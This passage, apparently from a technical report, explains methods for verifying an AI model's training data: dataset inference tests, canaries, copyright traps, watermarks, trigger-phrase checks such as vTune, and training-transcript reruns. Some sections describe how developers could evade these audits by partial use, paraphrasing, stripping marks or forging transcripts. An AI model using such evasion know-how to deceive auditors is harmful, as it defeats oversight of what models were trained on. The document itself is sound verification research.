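Zhao and colleagues tried to generate the missing held-out collection. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts worked badly. The paraphrases used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" too often, and a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Fine-tuning a model on part of the suspect collection worked better. They cut the remaining texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and had this model write a new ending for each. They then used the real endings as the suspect collection and the new endings as the held-out one, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

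Even a small difference between the real and artificial endings can cause a false positive, so they added a correction. They trained one classifier to distinguish them using only the text, and a second that also received the suspect model's membership scores. If the model never trained on the real endings, the scores should not help, so the test checks whether the second classifier is significantly better than the first.

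For each of 16 parts of the Pile, the test gave a p-value of 0.04 or less for text that Pythia had trained on and 0.06 or more for text it had not, so it made no errors at a threshold of 0.05. But the margin was small. At the threshold of 0.1 used in the 2024 work, the test would have wrongly identified four of the 16 unused collections as training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test at that looser threshold with 2,000 documents per collection, which is closer to what a verifier might have. The test detected none of the 16 cases in which the model had trained on the text and gave false positives in four of the 16 cases in which it had not. With so little text to learn from, the generator wrote endings that a classifier could easily identify. When they used the synthetic text that Zhao and colleagues released, which came from a generator trained on much more data, the false positives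 disappeared, but the test still detected only seven of the 16 cases in which the model had trained on the text.

Another method, CoDeC, needs no held-out collection. It checks whether showing the model one item from a dataset helps it predict another, on the theory that such examples help less if the model has already been trained on the dataset. CoDeC flagged the dataset as used in all 32 cases, including those where it wasn't. Across all three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 results were correct.

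### What a negative result means

A dataset inference test has two possible outcomes, "used" and "inconclusive". A high p-value means that the verifier has not found evidence of use, and how much this says about the developer's claim depends on the test's power. If the developer used a fraction f of the collection, the average gap shrinks to f × d, and the power at a false positive rate of 5% is approximately

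power = Φ(f × d × √(n/2) − 1.645)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. For the signal with an AUC of 0.53 and perfectly matched collections, this gives:

| Items in each collection | Share the developer used | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 77% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 77% |

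If the developer used a tenth of the collection, the test detects it 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it wrongly flags honest developers. Restoring the test's power takes a hundred times as many items, because the signal is ten times weaker and precision grows only with the square root of the number of items.

Suppose a verifier thinks Tern-7B's developer is equally likely to have used the publisher's catalogue or avoided it. If the developer used either all of the catalogue or none of it, an inconclusive test on 1,000 items lowers the probability of use from 50% to about 20%. If the developer used either a tenth of the catalogue or none of it, the same result lowers the probability only to 49%. A "not detected" result is therefore almost no support for a claim that the developer excluded the catalogue completely.

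In experiments, the 2024 method also often missed datasets that had been used in full. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, ran it on a small model they had trained on five known datasets. The method detected two of the five at the 5% threshold. Zarzecki and colleagues found that it missed the training questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in every medical model they tested.

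Shetty and colleagues therefore designed PRISM, a test for evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. The verifier starts with a reference model that cannot have trained on the disputed dataset, for instance because it is older than the dataset. The verifier then makes a second version by fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the suspect model's predictions. Next, the verifier uses each of the three models to rank the documents by how low a probability the model assigns to their least predictable tokens. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the reference model's than to the fine-tuned version's, this counts as evidence that the suspect model did not train on the dataset.

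PRISM correctly cleared four models of training on eight datasets they had not used, and didn't clear a fifth model that had used them all. But when Shetty and colleagues replaced the reference model with either of two smaller ones, PRISM wrongly cleared the fifth model of using three out of four datasets. The fifth model had only 410 million weights, so it is unclear how large a reference model a verifier would need for a commercial model. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of the dataset or none of it, so it doesn't cover partial use, which is the hardest case to detect.

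If a developer may have used only part of a dataset, a verifier would ideally estimate how much of it was used. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators. The method treats the suspect images' scores as a mixture of members' and non-members' scores, using artificial variations of the images as the non-members, and calculates which proportions best fit the mixture. On one generator, with 1,000 suspect images, the estimates were off by about six percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish half from all, but not 5% from nothing. The tests left out cases in which the developer had used none of the images, so the results can't show how often the method would wrongly report some use in such cases.

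### How a motivated developer could avoid detection

A developer can easily exploit the test's weakness at detecting partial use. It could take a tenth of the catalogue from each of ten similar publishers and get about as much text as from one full catalogue, while each publisher's test on 1,000 passages would have the 8% power in the table. Mixing in other data or removing duplicates can also weaken the signal from each item, though mixing in other data doesn't by itself reduce the share of a catalogue that the developer used.

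If a developer paraphrases the books before training, single-text tests largely fail to detect that they were used, and averaging can't recover a signal that is absent from the individual texts. The verifier could test paraphrases too, but would have to guess wording close to the developer's. Comparing originals with paraphrases can also produce false positives. When Shetty and colleagues tried PaCoST, an existing test of this type, it wrongly flagged three of five datasets that a model had not used, probably because paraphrasing changes the style.

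Developers can refuse to reveal the loss, and many commercial services already return only text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2025) describes a method that needs only a model's text answers. The verifier fine-tunes several reference models on the suspect dataset, keeps copies without that fine-tuning, and checks which group the suspect model's answers resemble more. This works because fine-tuning can make a model closely repeat its training answers. After three passes over a dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly the same answer as the dataset to 869 of its 2,136 classification questions, up from 168 before fine-tuning.

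This method remained accurate when the suspect model's answers were reworded, but that hides the use of a dataset much less effectively than rewording the training data. It also remained accurate when the developer had removed the most revealing items before training, but it failed when the developer had trained on less than half of the dataset. The results are most relevant to fine-tuning and are weak evidence about books that a developer used earlier in training.

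Testing a chat service can spoil the held-out collection for later tests. The verifier has to send the private texts to the developer, which could save them and train its next model on them. A later test would then find no difference between the two collections. A verifier with a copy of the weights can avoid this by running the test on its own computers.

Some ways of hiding that a dataset was used make the model worse. Szyller and colleagues evaded the original image test by training on deliberately distorted images, which reduced accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points. A company might not accept that loss in a product, but leaving out nine-tenths of one publisher's catalogue would probably make the model only slightly worse.

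## Planting marks in data before a developer collects it

The tests for single texts and whole datasets compare text that a developer may have used with text it did not use, and they often fail because the two differ in some other way. An owner can avoid this by adding something random to the data before publishing it. A *canary* is a random string that the owner plants to test later whether a model trained on it. The held-out collection is then the strings that the owner could have planted but didn't, which differ from the canary only by chance.

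### Why a random draw solves the false positive problem

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that membership tests can't prove the use of an ordinary text, accept canaries as proof. They imagine a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. To test a model, the site computes the model's loss on the real identifier and on the other identifiers it could have chosen, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on the article, the real identifier would rank near the top only by chance.

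They prove this with a short lemma. Suppose the owner draws the canary at random from N equally likely strings, and the model was never trained on it. The chance that the canary ranks among the k least surprising strings is then at most k/N.

1. Take any one model whose training did not depend on the draw. Its losses put the N strings in a fixed order, and at most k of them can hold the first k places (tied strings all get the worst of the places they share). The owner had a 1/N chance of drawing each string, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k × 1/N.
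2. This is true of every such model, however the developer trained it. It is therefore also true on average over all the models that the developer might have produced.

The second step removes the need to retrain models without the text. One model is enough because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. It doesn't matter if that model happens to predict one of the strings very well for reasons unrelated to training on it, because the owner had only a 1/N chance of drawing that string.

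Suppose a newspaper expects Tern-7B's developer to collect its articles. The newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and plants it in the articles as a canary. It later ranks all 1,000 strings by Tern-7B's loss, lowest first, and divides the canary's rank by 1,000 to get a p-value. If the canary ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. If it ranks tenth, the p-value is 0.01, and if it ranks 300th, the p-value is 0.3, which is no evidence of use. A p-value of one in a million would take a million strings. When the set is too large to test in full, the newspaper can compare the canary with 999 others drawn at random from the same set and again divide its rank by 1,000.

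The lemma requires the canary to be drawn independently, with every string equally likely, so a computer should choose it rather than an editor. Publishing the canary must also leave other web pages unchanged. People quote headlines, but hardly anyone will quote a meaningless string, especially one in page code that browsers don't display. If another site copies the article with its canary, a positive test will still show that the model trained on the marked text, but not where the developer got it. The owner should also keep the unused strings secret, because a developer with the full list could train on all 1,000 strings, and the canary would no longer stand out.

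### Turning the draw into evidence

A dishonest owner could test the model first and then invent 999 alternatives that are harder for the model than the canary. To show that this didn't happen, the owner should work in the following order.

1. Generate the strings, and write down how the test will compute the loss and which ranks will count as positive.
2. Hash the list together with these rules, and have an outsider record the hash and the date.
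3. Draw the canary and publish the data with it.
4. Wait until the developer releases a model that could have trained on the data.
5. Compute the losses and rank the strings.
6. Reveal the list and the rules, so that anyone can recompute the hash and repeat the test.

The hash proves that the list is old but not that the draw was random. The owner could have picked the string that was already easiest for existing models to predict. To rule this out, the owner can use a public lottery held after the date of the hash to choose the string. The owner should also report every test, since about one in 100 unused canaries will pass at the 1% level by luck. If the test goes through a chat service, the developer receives the whole list, so the owner needs new strings for the next model.

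### Random strings and copyright traps

The lemma limits false positives but does not guarantee power, which depends on how well the model memorizes the canary. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended the same random string to many documents and trained small models on them. The loss on the string fell as more documents carried it, but fell little further beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because the average loss per character varies less between unused strings when the strings are longer. With the number of marked documents fixed at 256, the signal weakened as the training data grew in a model with 70 million weights, but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

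They then tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, without planting anything. Its training data includes programmers' posts that contain file hashes, which look like random strings. Wei and colleagues compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length. They estimate that a hash must occur about 90 times to be detected reliably at a 5% false positive rate. Some of the longest hashes needed far fewer. One that occurred only 12 times had a loss ten standard deviations from the average, a p-value of about 10⁻²³ if the losses follow a bell curve. Two others occurred many times but gave weak signals because they were repeated within the same document. An owner should therefore spread a canary over many pages.

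In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested whether planted text could reveal that a model was trained on a book, much as mapmakers used to draw invented streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. They generated passages of largely meaningless text and inserted one passage, repeated up to 1,000 times, into each of several thousand public-domain books. CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, was then trained on 3 trillion tokens that included each book twice. The table gives the AUC of their best test for distinguishing the planted passages from similar ones they had left out.

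| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Meeus and colleagues give no p-values, but the lemma can be used to estimate them roughly. At an AUC of 0.748, a planted trap outranks about 75% of the unused ones, so among 1,000 strings it would rank about 250th on average, for a p-value of 0.25. One book is therefore weak evidence, even with 1,000 repetitions of a long trap. A publisher could combine results from many books, and if the scores follow bell curves, about 11 books would bring a typical p-value down to 0.001. The traps improved on ordinary membership tests, which scored at most 0.524 on books without traps.

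BLOOM needed far fewer repetitions, perhaps because it has 135 times as many weights and trained on roughly an eighth as much text. A newspaper can't determine from either result how many copies of a canary it would need for a current commercial model, which may be both larger and trained on more text.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A *data watermark* is a statistical pattern hidden in data, which a model trained on that data may reproduce. In the usual method for text, a formula uses a secret key and the preceding word or two to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each word. The owner has a language model paraphrase the text, favoring green words. The result reads normally, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

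In unmarked text, each word has a chance γ of being green, where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A text of T words should therefore contain about γT green words, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If it actually contains g, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it has 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and the p-value is about 0.00001.

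This tests whether a text carries the watermark. To test a model, the verifier instead counts green words among the words the model generates or predicts, where the pattern is much fainter. If training raised the share of green words from 50% to only 51%, the verifier would need 44,100 words to reach the same z.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the pattern survives training. They had one 7-billion-weight Llama model write 100,000 watermarked instructions with answers. They mixed these with unmarked ones in various proportions and fine-tuned another 7-billion-weight Llama model on each mixture for three passes.

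| Verifier's access | Text used for the test | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The marked text in the training data | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | The marked text in the training data | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | New text with the same watermark | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Replies only | New text with the same watermark | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

A verifier with the weights feeds marked text to the model and checks whether its top prediction for each next word is green. This test is sensitive because the model learned to prefer green words only after particular sequences of words, and the marked text contains those sequences. When the researchers had only the model's replies, they had to generate about 1.5 million tokens.

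The method can also provide evidence of distillation, which comparisons of weights can't detect. A company that watermarks its chatbot's replies can look for the same watermark in a rival's model. The rival can weaken the trace by fine-tuning again on human-written text. When Sander and colleagues did this to a model trained on 10% marked data, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence.

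The formula for z treats the words as independent, which can produce false accusations. A model that repeats green phrases from the verifier's prompt will score highly even if it never trained on marked text. In the tests that used only replies, clean models had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ until the researchers stopped counting repeated word sequences and sequences found in the prompt.

Even careful counting may not be enough, because a key can happen to suit a particular model and text, as Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. They return to the k/N lemma, scoring the model with the true key and with, for example, 999 random keys that nobody used, then dividing the true key's rank by 1,000.

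They tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, using documents about invented events. When a key marked 750 documents and the model trained on them at least twice, the test separated trained from untrained models perfectly, though on very few trials. When each key marked about 94 documents and the model trained on them once, the test did little better than guessing. Tests based on the loss were nearly perfect in most of the same conditions, but they needed matching unmarked data or other models for comparison, which the watermark test does not.

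### Publishing one version and keeping the others

Instead of unpublished drafts, which make a poor comparison, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use paraphrases. A language model rewrites each document several times, with a different watermark key for each version. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. For each document, the verifier then computes

d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

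A t-test checks whether the average d is significantly below zero. The test compares each document only with versions of itself, so differences in topic and difficulty largely cancel out.

The researchers tested this by continuing to train a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on a few billion tokens of web text and the marked documents. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹² for abstracts of 500 research papers and 0.0024 for 44 newsletter posts. For four sets of test questions, where each question appeared only once in the training data, the p-values ranged from 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁴. These results are much stronger than those for copyright traps, but they come from a short final stretch of training, and a developer that trained from random weights would mix the same documents into far more text.

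Publication could bias the test, because websites that quote the abstract will use the published wording, and a model could learn that wording from them. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication can't bias the test because the private versions have the same meaning as the published one, but that only rules out bias from the ideas.

STAMP's false positive rate is a more serious problem. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, ran STAMP on models that had never seen the marked data. The threshold was set for a false positive rate of 5%, but the actual rate reached 15.8%. The t-test counts each document as separate evidence, but when all the documents share a few keys, a key that happens to suit the model gives the same advantage to every document marked with it.

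An owner could fix this by having a computer choose at random, separately for each document, which version to publish. The verifier would compute the average d for the published versions and for 999 other random selections, then rank the published versions' average among the 1,000. The lemma would again give the p-value.

Owners may also dislike the paraphrases. When the researchers asked authors about 40 rewritten abstracts, the authors found 28 acceptable or better than the original, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Novelists would probably accept fewer paraphrases of their work.

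### Marks that appear in replies

The STAMP and random-string tests require the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial services hide. Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that a verifier can detect from the model's replies alone. The owner draws 250 pairs of common words at random and keeps them secret. A language model lightly edits the texts so that the two words in a pair occur together more often. If "Moon" and "scientists" were a pair, the model might add "found by scientists" to a question about the Moon.

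To test a model, the verifier collects 20,000 replies and flags word pairs that occur together unusually often compared with the original texts. If the model never saw the marked data, the test should flag secret pairs at the same rate as any others. If it flags 10% of all possible pairs, it should flag about 25 of the 250 secret ones. Flagging 40 would give a p-value of about 0.002. This calculation is valid whichever words the model tends to use together, because the owner drew the secret pairs at random.

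The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on 1,000 marked test questions at a time. At a 5% threshold, they detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 10 of 60 when they counted green words in replies. When they diluted the marked questions to 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, they still detected the mark in the two larger models (p-values of 0.014 and 0.048) but not in the two smaller ones (about 0.18 and 0.19).

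A data owner can also plant invented facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about something that doesn't exist. Filters are less likely to catch these passages than a random string, and a verifier can later ask the model about the invented subject. The method is a poor fit for a newspaper because it can't print false facts, and other websites might repeat them.

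There is little evidence at the scale of a commercial model. BLOOM is by far the largest model in these studies of text marks, and the hashes were in its training data by accident. Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and describe detection after full-scale training as an open problem.

### Images and fine-tuning services

The word "radioactive" in the title of Sander and colleagues' paper comes from earlier work on images. In 2020, Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues made small random changes to images that left a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them. The data's owner again knows which random change it made, so it can calculate how often a classifier trained on other images would show the same trace by chance.

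Planted data can also help a customer check that a company has used the customer's data. Suppose a hospital pays a provider to fine-tune a model on its records. The provider could save money by returning the original model unchanged. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues add a few examples to the customer's data, equal to 0.5% of the dataset in their experiments. Each example pairs an ordinary question that ends with a trigger phrase with an answer that begins with an unlikely signature phrase. Afterwards, the customer asks the model questions containing the trigger and checks how many replies begin with the signature. In the experiments, a model passed if at least 10% did.

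The p-value is the chance that a provider who skipped the training would pass by guessing the signature. It was around 10⁻⁴⁰ in tests on models including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The exact figure depends on an estimate of the most likely signature from 1,600 samples. Those samples could miss a more likely one, but the p-value would still be very small even if the estimate were well off.

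A provider trying to cheat would want to find the planted examples and train only on them, which would be very cheap, whereas a developer hiding its sources would want to remove them. The researchers base the phrases on the customer's own data to make them harder to spot, and report that the method withstood the attacks they tried. A pass is strong evidence that the provider used the planted examples, but weaker evidence that it used all the rest. A failure doesn't prove that the provider skipped the training.

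### How marks get lost or removed

A novelist whose book a developer has already collected could plant a canary in a new edition, but the test would not show whether the developer had trained a model on copies of the old one.

Developers may also remove marks by accident. A filter that removes repeated passages would catch a canary repeated on 1,000 pages. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another, to get past such filters, but concedes that an informed and motivated adversary could still target them. Meeus and colleagues also confirmed that a common web crawler collects text hidden in a page's code, but a developer may discard it later when extracting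 the article from the page.

Watermarks in the wording don't depend on a repeated string, and they survive light editing fairly well. In one test by Huang and colleagues, replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms raised the p-value from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0013, which is still good evidence. But the researchers don't claim that the marks withstand complete rewriting, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark can survive every possible rewrite. Paraphrasing before training can therefore remove these marks too, and a developer that rewrites web text only to improve its quality might erase them unknowingly.

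## Checking a training transcript by rerunning parts of it

Membership tests and planted marks depend on traces in the finished model, and a developer can weaken those traces by rewriting text before training. A verifier who has the training transcript can check the training itself. Suppose Tern-7B's transcript records that 500 steps of training on certain documents turned checkpoint 40 into checkpoint 41. The verifier can load checkpoint 40, repeat those steps and see whether the result matches checkpoint 41.

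### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check for disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the history of the training that produced them. The five-step *proof-of-learning* protocol checks a transcript to show that somebody did the work of training.

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records which data items went into each step, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
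2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and dates it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier runs a standard statistical test of whether they fit the distribution named in the record. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a valid transcript of its own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and reruns the segments with the largest movements from each pass through the data.
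5. The verifier accepts the transcript if every rerun ends within a set distance of the reported checkpoint.

The third step tests the claim that training began from random weights. Jia and colleagues found that a small image classifier's weights stopped passing the test after about seven training steps on average, and a larger classifier's after one. At that point, both classifiers were still barely better than guessing. A developer that started from somebody else's finished model would fail the test unless it also forged the beginning of the record.

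Rerunning part of the training requires other saved information as well as the weights. Most developers train with an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to calculate the next step. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning by an outside company, therefore requires each checkpoint to include these averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning rate schedule and the current position in the data. With two bytes for each weight and eight for its averages, a full checkpoint of Tern-7B would take about 70 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take about 70 terabytes. A large developer can afford that much storage, but has to decide to keep the files before training starts.

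### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, both sums round back down to 100. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently. Each training step starts from the rounded result of the one before, so small rounding differences can grow.

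Jia and colleagues measured how far apart repeated runs of the same training end up. They trained a small image classifier twice from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained models. The ratio was 0.001 after one step but 0.96 after 200 passes through the data, so two honest runs of the same recipe ended up almost as far apart as unrelated models. A setting that makes the software's operations repeatable lowered the ratio to 0.57, but it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with a larger classifier.

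Rerunning the whole training and comparing the final weights would therefore prove nothing. The verifier has to rerun short segments, each from a reported checkpoint, and allow some tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) measures the error of a rerun as

error = |rerun's end − reported end| / |rerun's end − start|

where the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier first reruns segments of its own honest training to see how large the error gets, then multiplies the largest value by a safety margin. If honest errors reach 2% and the margin is 3, the verifier accepts errors up to 6%. A wider tolerance leaves more room for forgery, while a narrower one rejects more honest developers.

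Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, try to tighten the tolerance by comparing gradients, the computed directions and sizes of the changes to each weight, instead of the weights. They calibrated the tolerance by running the same training on ten types of GPU. Fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% failed when they reused the tolerance with other data, settings or GPUs. Their system added 14.3% computing overhead. It stopped every attack they tried, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, but they designed the attacks themselves. They also studied fine-tuning by a hired provider, where the customer specifies the data in advance, whereas a verifier checking a developer's own record has no such independent specification.

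### Making training exactly reproducible

The auditor needs no tolerance if the rerun can reproduce the developer's results exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer computes with extra digits, rounds the results regularly and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor who copies those rounding decisions gets the same numbers on a different GPU. The method gave exact matches across three Nvidia GPU types when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model.

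If reruns match exactly, the trainer and the auditor can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues use this to settle disputes. The auditor repeats the entire training, and if the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they can find the disputed segment in about ten comparisons, and a judge needs to rerun only that segment. Repeating the entire training is still far too expensive for a large commercial model.

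*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of exact reruns, in which a team at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights. The team fixed the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way the chips combined their results. Training took 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, or about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. The team published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and should get the same result down to the last bit. Engineering problems forced the team to restart from a checkpoint several times, and they used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that training had resumed correctly.

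Exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software, and the auditor has to rely on Gensyn's proprietary library. Few commercial developers would voluntarily accept such a slowdown. A less demanding option is to make training repeatable only on the same kind of machine. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this throughout the training software for its large model DeepSeek-V4. A verifier would then need matching chips and software, which a regulator could perhaps rent from the developer's supplier.

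### How many segments to rerun

The formula for finding a pirated book in a random sample of documents also applies to segments. If a fraction f of them is false, n random reruns catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| False segments | 20 reruns | 59 reruns | 300 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The number of reruns needed depends on f, the share of segments that are false, and hardly at all on the transcript's length. Roughly 3/f reruns give a 95% chance of catching a forger. The amount of computation they take also depends on how many segments the developer divided the training into. If Tern-7B's transcript has 1,000 equal segments, 59 reruns take 5.9% of the original computation, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 3,400 hours.

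The table assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If only half of the false segments differ from their reruns by more than the tolerance, 59 reruns catch a forger with 5% false segments 78% of the time instead of 95%. If one honest segment in 200 fails by chance, 59 reruns of an honest transcript will also produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. A verifier should therefore rerun a failed segment several times, preferably on different machines, before accusing anyone.

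The calculation also requires the developer to commit to the whole transcript, for instance by publishing its hash, before anyone draws the segments. Otherwise the developer could alter the selected segments. SciCheck and OVIG both draw segments at random after this commitment. Jia and colleagues' rule of rerunning the segments with the largest weight changes finds suspicious jumps efficiently, but a developer can predict which segments it will select. A verifier can sensibly combine this rule with random draws.

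Random checks are likely to miss a rare false step. If just one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps were false, an auditor would have to rerun about 77,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers, which could work for a public model but not for one whose data is secret.

### Proof-of-training-data

Forged transcripts defeated the first proof-of-learning scheme, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to solve a harder problem. Proof-of-learning has to stop only cheats who want to spend less on computing than honest training would cost. A developer hiding a pirated library may be willing to spend more. In a *proof-of-training-data* protocol, the developer hands over a transcript that supposedly produced the final weights, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol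 is valid if two conditions hold, with both δ₁ and δ₂ small:

Pr[verifier accepts a true transcript] ≥ 1 − δ₁
Pr[verifier rejects a transcript with false data] ≥ 1 − δ₂

The second condition must hold for every false transcript that anyone could feasibly compute. Choi and colleagues say that nobody can yet prove this for a practical method, so they collected the known kinds of forgery and tested their defences against them. They also say that a method that uses much less compute than full retraining will almost certainly fail to detect a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items.

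Their first defence takes away the developer's freedom to choose convenient starting weights or arrange the data to suit a forged history. The developer hashes every data item, joins the hashes together with a number of its choice, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(item 1), H(item 2), …, H(last item), chosen number)

A public formula turns this seed into the starting weights, the data order and a set of items to withhold from training. Any change to the data changes the seed and therefore all three. The developer can change the number it chose, as honest developers need to do when repeating experiments, but it can find a convenient result only by trial and error. The argument that this makes forgery impractical is informal, and Choi and colleagues note that it fails for some very simple models, which reach the same final weights from any starting weights.

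### What a model has just seen

The second defence checks every segment without retraining. Choi and colleagues discovered that a language model briefly overfits to the text it has just trained on. They define how well a checkpoint has memorised an item as

memorisation = average loss on withheld items − loss on this item

On average, memorisation of a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then fades. A verifier can therefore check whether the claimed data match the checkpoints by computing, for each item, how much memorisation rises from the checkpoint before the segment to the one after it.

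These jumps can confirm the order of the data. If the developer trained on a different random selection in that segment, each claimed item has a 50% chance of a jump above the median for the whole training set. If 70 of 100 claimed items have jumps above the median, the p-value is about 0.00004, which is strong evidence that the developer used the claimed order.

They can also limit how much of the claimed data the developer left out. The verifier finds the value that 10% of the withheld items' jumps fall below, and counts how many of the claimed items' jumps fall below it too. Suppose the count is 3%, and the developer secretly skipped a share a of the segment. Skipped items behave like withheld ones, so about 10% of them fall below the cut-off, and these alone make up a × 10% of the claimed items. Any trained items below the cut-off only add to the count. So

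a × 10% ≤ 3%, and a ≤ 3% / 10% = 30%

The developer skipped at most 30% of the segment and may have skipped nothing, since some properly trained items also show small jumps. A high value is therefore a reason to rerun the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

The bound is itself uncertain. If the 3% comes from a sample of 1,000 claimed items, sampling error alone could put the true bound at about 40%. The derivation also assumes that the developer skipped items at random, but a developer trying to hide the omission could choose which items to skip. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the estimate was sometimes lower than the share they had actually removed.

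### Which false transcripts the tests caught

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They then falsified the record in several ways.

| False transcript | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two different training runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | An abrupt jump in the weights, and no lasting memorisation of data from before the join |
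| Invented checkpoints in place of real training | No peak in memorisation after the claimed data |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | A higher estimate of the skipped share than for honest segments |
| 50% more text of the same kind added to one segment | An unusually large movement of the weights |
| 5% more data of a different kind (computer code) added to one segment | An unusually large movement of the weights |

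A verifier who checked only the loss on withheld text would have missed the invented checkpoints, because the researchers could choose them to make the loss curve look normal. The memorisation test detected the invented checkpoints using 1% of the data.

The researchers also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The peak was clearer in larger models. In the smallest model it faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but in the largest it remained visible at the last checkpoints. This is encouraging for commercial models, though they are much larger than a billion weights.

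The memorisation tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples: the claimed items at two checkpoints, some withheld items and some items from elsewhere in the training data. Each sample is 1% the size of a segment, and computing the loss on an item takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. Rerunning parts of the training takes additional compute.

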